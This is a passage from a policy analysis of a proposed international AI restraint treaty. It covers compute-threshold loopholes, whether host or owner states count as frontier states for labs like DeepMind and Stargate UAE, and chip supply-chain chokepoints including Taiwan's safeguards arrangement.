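Distillation lets a developer get much of the benefit of a large training run without doing one. Microsoft's phi-4 trained largely on text generated by other models and, according to the abstract of its technical report, substantially surpassed its "teacher", GPT-4, in science and mathematics. Epoch estimates that phi-4 used about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of its estimate for GPT-4. A state whose laboratory trained a model this way would not meet even a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. Drafters could add the teacher's compute to the new model's, but then every small company that trained on GPT-4's answers would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer that secretly copied a model would not admit it. It is probably better to accept that the compute test misses distilled models and rely on another criterion to catch them.

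Reinforcement learning is easier to deal with. After the main training (pre-training), the model attempts problems and developers' software adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should cover such later stages. DeepSeek made R1 by applying about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of further training to its earlier model V3, which had taken 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the further training doesn't take the total past any threshold discussed here. But a laboratory that spent 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning would exceed a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if both counted. Both should count, because otherwise developers could stay under the threshold by moving more of the work into the later stage. SB 53 already adds the stages together.

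Adding up the compute from every training stage overstates what a state has done when someone else did the first stage. AI Singapore, a national research programme, made SEA-LION v3 by training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B further on Southeast Asian languages. The table in *Compute-intensive models* lists SEA-LION v3 at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but AI Singapore contributed only about 1% of that. If the whole total counted, Singapore would join the states above 10²⁴ FLOP after a few weeks' work on at most 128 chips, and any other country that downloaded the model could do the same.

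A better rule counts only the FLOP that entities in a state used themselves, and sets a lower threshold for further training of other people's models. Scher and colleagues set their limits similarly, banning further training from a tenth of the level for new models. If the membership thresholds were 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ FLOP for further training, Singapore would fall just short of the lower one, with the 8 × 10²² FLOP used for SEA-LION. The Chinese company Tigerobo would have crossed it, having used at least about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to further train Meta's Llama 2.

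Two countries can also share a training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half in a data centre in Japan and half in one in South Korea. If each state counts only the compute used on its territory, neither reaches 10²⁵, even though the full run exceeds it. Crediting the full run to both states would close this gap and prevent mid-sized powers from staying off the list by splitting a joint project. But it would also include a state that hosted 1% of the chips, so the rule would need a minimum share of the run, perhaps a tenth.

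Finally, a state can keep its training runs just below the threshold. A developer can easily plan this with the formula, because it knows the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 4.1 trillion tokens, the run would have stayed just under 10²⁵. A model trained slightly below the threshold is almost as capable as one trained at it. If algorithmic progress continues at the threefold rate, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP next year will produce a model as capable as one trained with almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, so the state could keep improving its models every year without ever having to join.

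A developer can also combine two smaller models. DeepSeek made its V2.5 by merging two related models. Neither had taken more than 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but Epoch put the total for the merged model at 1.8 × 10²⁴, counting their shared training once. A threshold of 1.5 × 10²⁴ would have missed V2.5 as well as the two original models unless the rule covered merging. Drafters also have to specify how operations are counted, because chips can work faster with less precise numbers. Under the MIRI team's definition, a developer counts the operations it performed or their equivalent in 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher.

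### A definite act that developers can keep secret

The best defence of this test is that a completed training run is a definite act. A government can leave its chips idle or order its developers to do badly on a benchmark, but it cannot undo a run. A run is also evidence of skill, since the developer had to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and produce a useful model. In both respects it resembles the nuclear explosion that the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses as its test.

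Unlike a nuclear explosion, however, a training run produces no seismic signal that other countries can detect. No general rule requires developers to disclose what they have trained, so the public data have large gaps. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were probably smaller but could not rule out. Stanford HAI cautions that Epoch's hand-selected set of notable models is not a census.

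Epoch AI thinks that the largest models of their time generally become public. That is plausible for companies, which need customers, but much less plausible for a defence ministry. The EU's law requires developers to notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which should give the Commission better figures than Epoch has, but it does not cover a model that a foreign army trains and keeps for its own use.

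A restraint agreement could require more disclosure. Scher and colleagues propose requiring parties to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP before any run above 10²² FLOP. But this duty would apply only to parties, and drafters need the membership test to determine which states must become parties. They would have to rely on intelligence, leaks and what governments choose to announce to assess states that haven't joined.

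Depending on what membership brings, a government may have reason to keep quiet about a large training run to avoid the limits, or to exaggerate a small one to get a seat on the council. If a state claims to have passed the threshold, others can ask for its training records, but they can't do this for a run they don't know about. Aramco's claim of seven trillion data points would be a good one to check first.

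## Hosting a frontier laboratory versus owning one

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is in California. Britain is therefore DeepMind's host state and the United States its owner state. A restraint agreement could treat hosts, owners or both as frontier states. The choice depends on which government could make a laboratory stop, and on whether the work could then continue somewhere else.

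### Four links between a state and a laboratory

A laboratory's staff, data centres, controlling owner and customers can all be in different states. Each of these connections gives a government a different way to influence a training run.

| What the state has | What its government could order | Who could restart the work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People on its territory must stop working on the run | The parent company, with staff in another country |
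| Data centres | The operator must switch off the chips; the government can also cut the power or seize them | Anyone with a copy of the half-trained model and enough chips in another country |
| Controlling owner | The parent must stop the run at every site it controls | Staff who leave for a company under another government |
| Customers | Nobody may sell the model there | Nobody needs to, because the run never stopped |

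Most governments would need a new law before they could give these orders. A restraint agreement would require its parties to pass one, so the most important consideration for membership is whom that law would reach.

Developers can move a half-finished training run fairly easily because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies from which training can resume. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 16 terabytes, because the training software stores several numbers for each parameter. Copying it over a 10-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours. The new site also needs enough free chips, which would be much harder to find under a restraint agreement.

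Large cloud companies already move work between countries like this. The consultant Jesse Marks explained in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) that when an attack disables one of Amazon's data centres, its services move to another, typically abroad. A government that runs its own data centre usually has no second site. But services can move only if their data has been copied to another site. After strikes on two of its Emirati facilities in March 2026, Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept in only one zone.

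### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. The think tank Chatham House considers Britain's failure to keep the company onshore a major strategic loss. The researchers stayed in London, but Britain lost control of the company. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, and the combined laboratory now has staff in both countries.

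Google does not publish the locations of its training runs, and its technical report on the first Gemini models mentions chips in several data centres without saying where they are. The largest runs probably take place outside Britain. The country relies almost entirely on overseas data centres, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), and most British data centres were built for purposes other than AI. A British order could therefore stop researchers in London from supervising a run, but probably could not get the chips switched off.

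No British law in force gives ministers a specific power to stop a training run. Two existing laws come closest:

- **The National Security and Investment Act 2021** lets ministers review and block takeovers of AI companies, but Parliament passed it seven years after the sale of DeepMind. It also covers some transfers of technical knowledge, so ministers might try to use it if Alphabet moved code or models out of Britain. It is unclear how well this would work against a parent that already controls the company.
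- **The Civil Contingencies Act 2004** lets ministers make emergency regulations, lasting up to 30 days, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. This would suit an AI system that was already causing havoc better than a training run that might produce one.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026, would add powers over data centres. It would apply to any data centre service in Britain, even if the operator is foreign, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It would cover standalone data centres of 1 megawatt or more, and those that serve only their owner if they are 10 megawatts or more. These thresholds make sense for cybersecurity but would leave a large gap in a restraint agreement. At the world average of 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a company could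 run about 5,800 H100-equivalents in its own data centre without reaching 10 megawatts, enough to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days.

The bill would also let ministers give directions to the companies it regulates. In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed limiting these to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". In an earlier debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick wanted the directions to include removing, disabling or modifying hardware and software. Such directions would come much closer to a power to stop a run.

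Other members of Parliament wanted an explicit "kill switch". *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a Labour MP's proposal to let ministers shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that members of the House of Lords made a similar demand in September. The government refused, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesman added that blocking models in Britain would not stop companies from developing them elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. He was right about laboratories that train their models abroad, but a shutdown power would still help keep Britain from becoming a haven for other laboratories.

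The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections could alert ministers to a dangerous run, but ministers would need a further power to stop it.

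In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that a separate set of government pledges that month contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that other countries were developing much of the technology Britain would depend on.

Suppose Britain joined a restraint agreement, the United States did not, and Alphabet moved all of DeepMind's work to California. Britain would keep the researchers who declined to move and the AI Security Institute, which tests major American models before release. It could also ban Alphabet from selling new models in Britain, which the government calls the world's third-largest AI market. Alphabet would lose money and some good researchers, but it could continue training its models.

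Suppose that the United States joined and Britain did not. Congress could require Alphabet to make its subsidiaries everywhere, including in London, comply with the agreement. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran already bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. But other governments sometimes resist such orders. Since 1996 the EU has forbidden European companies to comply with some American sanctions, and Britain kept this rule when it left the EU.

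Even if Alphabet obeyed, its London researchers could resign and found a British company. They would need money and chips, but many of them already know how to train a frontier model. The United States would have no authority over the new company unless it had American owners or staff, or relied on American chips. Britain therefore matters to an agreement more for the models these researchers could train outside Alphabet than for its power over Alphabet.

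### Stargate UAE and Humain

The Gulf is the reverse case, with data centres in the region but most of the frontier researchers who would use them elsewhere. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a cluster near Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle, both American, would operate it.

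The first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that it was unclear in late October how far the work had progressed. In April an Iranian military video had named Stargate as a target. The Emirates have since begun to redesign the wider campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground and with air defences. The redesign is meant to protect against missiles, but smaller, buried sites would also be harder for inspectors to monitor.

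In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published a rule setting conditions on who may receive advanced AI chips in the Emirates (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, which depends on individual licences.

| Recipient | Controlled from | Access to advanced American chips in late 2026 |
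|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | UAE | No licence needed |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | UAE | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, and their subsidiaries | United States | No licence needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | UAE | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | UAE | Licence needed unless BIS approves the company |
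| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Revocable licence |

If G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April, they will have to apply to keep their status. The rule does not define the phrase. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean a U.S. headquarters, an American parent or a change of shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies. If G42 did become American, its data centres would no longer count as Emirati under a test based on ownership, even though the chips would be in the same place.

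The Emirati and American governments could each stop a training run at Stargate UAE. The Emirates could send in the police or cut the electricity, which state-backed companies supply. The United States could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop. OpenAI could then resume the run at an American site if Washington allowed it, but the Emirates could not resume it without OpenAI's model and staff.

They could, however, seize the chips. At the world average power use per H100-equivalent, 200 megawatts support about 118,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours. Falcon-180B's Emirati developers have already completed a larger run. The United States would presumably stop supplying chips and maintenance, but the installed chips would work for years. Export conditions therefore give Washington strong control over new data centres but less over existing ones.

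Saudi Arabia launched the company Humain in May 2025, with backing from its sovereign wealth fund, to build and run AI data centres. Later that year, the United States approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for Humain, which would do as much computing as almost 90,000 H100s. It approved the same number for G42. The United States has since given G42 a more secure status, whereas it can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user. Park attributes the difference partly to closer defence ties with the Emirates and to the American export-control officer stationed there.

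Saudi Arabia owns Humain and hosts its data centres, so it could lawfully order the company to stop a training run. If an American laboratory rented Humain's chips, Saudi Arabia could cut off its access but could not stop it from continuing elsewhere. The country would matter more to an agreement if Humain trained its own frontier models, because Saudi Arabia would then be the only state with direct authority over the developer.

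### Shares that carry no control

Gulf funds have also bought into American laboratories. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund is another Anthropic investor. According to EnterpriseAM, none of the Gulf investors holds 5% of Anthropic, the threshold at which the company would have had to disclose their stakes when it filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October.

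Anthropic has designed its shares so that even a large investor could not take control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that an independent trust elects most of the board and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If all the other shares had equal votes, an investor with 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the total and no say over the directors the trust elects. The real figure could be somewhat higher because some shares do not vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that shares meant for strategic business partners generally have no vote.

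SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns a much larger share of an American laboratory. By its own account, it held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Japan therefore has an ownership link to OpenAI, but it does not host the company's main research or training. The OpenAI Foundation, an American non-profit, kept control of the company when it reorganised in October 2025, although Microsoft held about 27%, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Microsoft's stake did not give it control, so SoftBank's smaller stake does not either. The Japanese government could forbid SoftBank to invest more, but it could not use SoftBank's shares to stop a training run.

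Investors may still have influence because the laboratories need so much money. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. Several large funds could slow it down by refusing to invest, at least until it found other investors. But their refusal would take months to have an effect, and a training run already in progress could finish by then.

Some Gulf investments do bring control. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts, which would support about 35,000 H100-equivalents. The Emirates could order Core42 to stop a run there, and so could the United States as the host.

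An ownership test needs to define control. It could require the power to appoint most of a laboratory's board, or to direct its work in some other way. Without such a condition, Qatar might become a frontier state through a small investment in Anthropic. Drafters could model the wording on American chip controls, which apply to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. They would also have to trace control through trusts and foundations, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not have an ordinary parent company.

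### The EU's control over its market

The EU has few frontier developers of its own, apart from Mistral in France, but foreign laboratories want to sell to its citizens and companies. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

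The Commission can demand documents, test a model and ask the developer to reduce serious risks or withdraw the model from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A large laboratory could probably afford the fine, but might find it harder to give up its European customers.

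The EU's powers under the AI Act do not include stopping a training run, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A laboratory could therefore train a model in California, use it only for its own research there, and have no obligations to the EU for that model. Internal research may be the most dangerous use of a frontier model, since it could help the laboratory build an even better one.

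Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but warns that regulation cannot substitute for a region's own AI capability. A threat to close the market would work best against a company that depends on European sales, and least well against a government-funded project.

Market bans could be more effective if many states imposed them together. A MIRI article proposes banning imports of AI services from states outside a halt. This would reduce their developers' income and protect law-abiding companies from cheaper competitors. The EU would be a valuable participant in such a ban even without a frontier laboratory. But the ban could begin without it, so market size alone is a poor reason to delay the whole agreement until the EU ratifies it.

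### If only owners counted

The main reason to count owners is that their governments can issue orders that apply to a laboratory's work in other countries. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Brookings. The order concerned access to finished models, but a similar one could cover training at every site the company controls. A state that only hosted the laboratory could not have achieved as much, because Anthropic could have moved the work to another country.

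An ownership test would also produce a short list of frontier states. The United States and China control nearly all the laboratories at or near the frontier, and so few other states could delay the agreement by not ratifying it.

But the list would omit Britain, since no British company controls a frontier laboratory. It would also omit Iceland and Malaysia, where a new company could rent data centres. A haven would join the list only once it had a locally owned frontier laboratory, and by then the laboratory might be close to finishing the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

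MIRI would try to close this gap by requiring each party to forbid its citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a state outside the agreement would still risk arrest. MIRI would also place auditors inside some organisations, offer whistleblowers asylum and create paid posts in safer research.

These duties would deter many people, especially those who want to go home one day. They would do less to deter someone who moved permanently to a country that refused to extradite them, and would not apply to researchers from countries outside the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that even a few researchers could give another state's programme a disproportionate boost.

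### If only hosts counted

Host governments can act directly on buildings, chips and people. They can send inspectors into a data centre without asking the operator's parent company, and can cut the power if the operator ignores an order. Moving 100,000 chips is also harder than registering a company in another country. A membership test based on hosting would include Iceland before anyone trained a model there, and would include Britain because DeepMind has staff there.

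However, a host can give up this power by agreement. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian permission. Emirati officials have shown interest in similar "digital embassies", according to EnterpriseAM, though no Gulf state had one by October 2026. A room that inspectors may not enter could also hold a few racks of AI chips, so a restraint agreement should not extend this immunity to more than a certain number of chips.

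The greater weakness of a host test is that it includes states that could stop a training run on their territory but could not stop the laboratory's work. If the Emirates shut down Stargate UAE, OpenAI would lose a data centre but keep its researchers, its models and its other sites. Like Iceland and Malaysia, the Emirates should accept the limits, but the agreement can enter into force before they ratify it. The same applies to any state where a laboratory opens a small office.

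The test would be more precise if it assessed staff and data centres separately. Britain has people who could start a frontier laboratory, while the United Arab Emirates has the land and electricity for one. Together they could build and run a laboratory, which neither could easily do alone, although they would still depend on other states for the chips.

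## Control over the chip supply chain

A state meets the last of the five criteria if it can deny others access to a critical part of the chip supply chain, whatever it builds itself. The Netherlands, for example, has no laboratory close to the frontier, but its government can decide whether a foreign company gets the machine it needs to make the most advanced chips. If the states with this kind of control join a restraint agreement, those that stay out may have few advanced chips for training AI.

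### From design to finished chip

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. Factories then build the circuits on discs of silicon. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Most AI chips use one generation of TSMC's manufacturing technology, which probably only two or three plants can produce.

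TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the smallest circuits. These machines fire a laser at droplets of tin to create the light, which mirrors then focus onto the silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the laser, and ASML's Californian subsidiary makes the light source.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The latest figures are for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

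Japan supplies many of the materials and some of the equipment used to make chips. Its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the circuit pattern is printed, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it for EUV lithography.

| Step | Main suppliers | Latest share | Effect if they refused to supply a chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | The vast majority of AI chips (2025) | It could keep using designs it already had |
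| Fabrication | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced AI processors (2025) | It would have to build its own plant, which takes years |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands, with German mirrors and lasers | All of it | Existing machines would run until they needed parts |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | Nearly all HBM (2025); 88% of all DRAM (2026) | Output would stop when its stocks ran out |
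| Materials and other equipment | Japan | Most photoresist | Output would fall within months, because photoresist spoils |

Making a chip requires every one of these steps, so a coalition could stop outsiders from making advanced chips by controlling only one, if its control were complete and outsiders had no stocks. The other chokepoints would be backups, so the more of them there are, the less the coalition depends on any one of the states that hold them.

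### The removal test

A state's share of a market does not show whether an agreement could manage without it. A more exact test removes the state and works out what outsiders could then get:

*State X counts if, with X outside the agreement and every other supplier inside, some non-member could still obtain Q H100-equivalents of frontier chips within P years.*

X sells whatever it can, while the other suppliers refuse to deal with X or any other non-member. X itself may be the non-member that ends up with the chips. P is how long the agreement lasts, and Q depends on how large a run the parties fear. If Q is 30,000 chips, a non-member could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

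**Taiwan** passes. If world capacity kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase by about 27 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 75,000 a day. If TSMC makes the processors for 90% of these, it could make enough for 30,000 H100-equivalents in about six weeks, even at a hundredth of its normal output. It already has the machines. Memory would be the main difficulty, although Micron makes some of its memory in Taiwan, which the Taiwanese government could seize.

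**South Korea** also passes, and it depends less on other countries than Taiwan does. Samsung makes HBM and uses EUV machines to make advanced processors. It has a much smaller share of the processor market than TSMC, but the test requires only 30,000 H100-equivalents. Korean plants would eventually run short of photoresist and spare parts, but probably well after making that many.

**Japan** probably fails if the agreement lasts three years. It has the materials, much of the equipment and a Micron memory plant, but little experience making advanced processors. The Japanese company Rapidus plans to start mass-producing them in 2027. If it succeeds, Japan could pass within a few years.

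**The Netherlands** fails over three years, even though it has a complete monopoly on EUV machines. It has no advanced chip plant, so it could do little with the machines, and ASML could not finish many new ones without German mirrors and American light sources. **Germany** also fails because it makes components for the machines but cannot assemble them.

| State | Three-year agreement | Thirty-year agreement |
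|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Counts | Counts |
| South Korea | Counts | Counts |
| Japan | Probably does not count | Counts |
| Netherlands | Does not count | Probably counts |
| Germany | Does not count | Probably counts |

The test hardly distinguishes between these states over thirty years, because any of them might have time to develop the missing steps. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

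The Dutch result also assumes that China is inside the agreement. China already has chip designers, factories and memory makers, and mainly lacks EUV machines. If it withdrew, the Netherlands would matter much more, because Dutch machines could give China most of what it was missing. Drafters should also test pairs of states, as they would under a share rule like Kyoto's. For example, South Korea and the Netherlands together could keep their chip plants running for longer than South Korea could alone.

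### Why MIRI would tolerate some non-members

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every state if its members control the supply of chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually break down or become obsolete. Members would monitor their own large clusters, so outsiders could not secretly rent them for a forbidden run.

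MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the agreement. It also names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players because of their place in the chip supply chain.

The draft agreement's trade rules follow from this argument. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but inspectors would track every sale. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Other advanced chips would also need authorisation for sale to non-members. The draft's definition of "advanced" starts at the 28-nanometre generation, which is more than a decade old, so the rule would affect phones and cars as well as data centres. It would give other countries a strong reason to join, but exporters would lose a lot of trade.

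Chip-making equipment would face stricter rules than the chips themselves, even between members. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Each sale would therefore require consensus on the Executive Council, so ASML could not sell a machine to TSMC unless both the United States and China approved. The Netherlands would have good reason to demand a council seat in return, or at least a guarantee that the council would not block routine sales.

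### Chips already outside

MIRI's argument depends heavily on how soon the chips already outside the coalition wear out. If a fraction *f* of a non-member's chips fails each year, the number left after *t* years is

*N* = *N*₀(1 − *f*)ᵗ,

where *N*₀ is the number it started with. Suppose a country stays outside with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If 10% fail each year, it still has about 35,000 after ten years. It would take 55 years to fall below 290, the number that can reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. If 30% fail each year, it falls below 290 after about 16 years.

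Obsolescence would be only a limited help to the coalition. An old chip loses commercial value when competitors have better ones, but it can still do as many operations as before. The draft would also ban members from designing more efficient AI chips, which would slow obsolescence.

Meanwhile, a non-member could look for better algorithms. If these reduce compute requirements by a factor of *r* each year, and a fraction *f* of the country's chips fail each year, its effective capacity changes by a factor of (1 − *f*)*r*. Capacity grows if *r* is above 1.11 when 10% of chips fail, or above 1.43 when 30% fail. The worldwide rate has been about three, according to Scher and colleagues. MIRI accepts that algorithmic progress could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little compute many years. That seems right for a country with a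 few hundred chips, but much less certain for one with 100,000.

### Smuggling

Even a well-run tracking system could fail by losing a very small share of chips. If factories make 27 million H100-equivalents a year and one in a thousand goes missing, outsiders gain 27,000 a year. To keep that gain below 290 a year, the coalition could lose no more than about one in 100,000. By the median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 equal about 4% of the world's stock at the end of that year.

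That record partly reflects weak enforcement. Smugglers mainly had to evade one government's controls, and nobody tracked each chip from the factory to its final site, which the draft would require. The draft would also let the Executive Council cap annual production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling. If the cap cut production to a tenth of today's rate and the same share of chips leaked, outsiders would get a tenth as many.

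Chip-making machines are much harder to smuggle than chips. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and its owner needs ASML's engineers to install it and keep it working. A coalition might therefore fail to stop a few thousand chips from reaching a non-member but still prevent that country from making its own.

### China's own chip industry

China is the best test of how long an export denial can hold. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, because the Dutch government has withheld a licence since 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If 2030 is right, the denial will have held for about eleven years.

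But China kept making AI chips. Huawei designs them, and the Chinese company SMIC makes them with older lithography machines that ASML was allowed to sell. This method takes more steps and wastes more silicon. China's lack of access to newer machines, one chokepoint in the supply chain, has therefore made its chips worse and scarcer.

CXMT's 9% share of the DRAM market shows that China can make ordinary memory in large volumes, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make. The research firm Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to fall as Korean companies begin to supply the latest generation of HBM in the last quarter of 2026. This suggests that Counterpoint doesn't expect CXMT to compete in that market soon.

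Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes an American strategy of staying 18 months ahead. Nvidia sells earlier generations of chips widely, and the income helps it pay for the next generation. Such a lead lasts only while the leader keeps improving its chips, so China could catch up if it stayed outside an agreement that banned research on better AI chips.

If China joins the agreement, its growing self-sufficiency in chipmaking creates a different problem. MIRI's argument depends on the coalition controlling every complete supply chain. Until recently, the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could ensure that by cooperating. Once China can make advanced chips without foreign help, it could supply a non-member on its own. Inspectors would then need as much access to SMIC's plants as to TSMC's. China would also have less to lose by withdrawing, since the other members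 could no longer cut off its chip supply.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is near the top of any list based on the supply chain, but only about a dozen states recognise it. The agreement would need both Taiwan and China, but China considers Taiwan a Chinese province and would not allow it to sign or accept a treaty that named it as a state.

Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement. Its government has repeatedly said it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it is not a party.

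The nuclear arrangement grew out of American exports. The United States agreed in 1955 to help Taiwan with civil nuclear power and at first did the inspections itself, according to Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the NSC. The IAEA later took over the inspections. The United States, Taiwan and the IAEA signed the current agreement on 6 December 1971, according to the IAEA's *Texte d'un accord de transfert de garanties prévues dans un accord bilatéral* (1972), six weeks after the UN gave China's seat to Beijing. The agreement has stayed in force even though the United States stopped recognizing Taiwan in 1979.

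IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out how it works:

- The IAEA keeps a list of the nuclear material, equipment and facilities that the United States has supplied to Taiwan. Taiwan promises not to use anything on the list for a military purpose.
- Plutonium and other fissile material that Taiwan produces with listed items comes under inspection as soon as it exists.
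- The United States suspends its own right to inspect the listed items. If the IAEA can no longer do the job, they come off the list and the American right revives.
- Taiwan can send listed items to another country only if suitable inspections will continue there.

Taiwan has also kept a nuclear expert in Austria since 1995 to work with the IAEA, and it accepts unannounced inspections. The IAEA handles the question of Taiwan's status quietly. Its June 2024 safeguards statement reports findings about "States" and adds in a footnote, "And Taiwan, China" (IAEA, 2024).

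Much of this would apply to chips. The list could cover American design software and manufacturing equipment in Taiwanese plants, and ASML's machines if the Netherlands joined. The rule about fissile material could become a rule that inspectors track every AI chip from the moment a listed machine makes it.

The politics would be harder because the United States now depends on Taiwan for most of its AI chips, whereas Taiwan depended on the United States for its nuclear technology. Many Taiwanese also believe that this dependence gives other countries a reason to defend the island, so a cap on chip production could seem to threaten its security. The draft would also let China veto decisions about inspections. Taiwan would be unlikely to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants, so the arrangement would probably need a right to refuse inspectors of particular nationalities.

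If Taiwan participates through an arrangement outside the treaty, drafters still need a way to make its participation a condition for the treaty to take effect. The condition could refer to factories instead of states. For example, the treaty might take effect only once inspectors were monitoring the plants that had made 95% of the previous year's advanced AI processors. If TSMC's Taiwanese plants made more than 5%, this threshold could not be met without monitoring them, and the treaty would not have to mention Taiwan. Taiwan would still have an effective veto, which China might reject however the condition was worded.

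### Pax Silica

Most of the chokepoint states already belong to Pax Silica, a group of governments that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The group excludes China. The first signatories of its declaration were the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

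By June, Pax Silica's members included the Netherlands, Germany, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The European Commission signed the declaration on behalf of the EU, separately from the EU's member states, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

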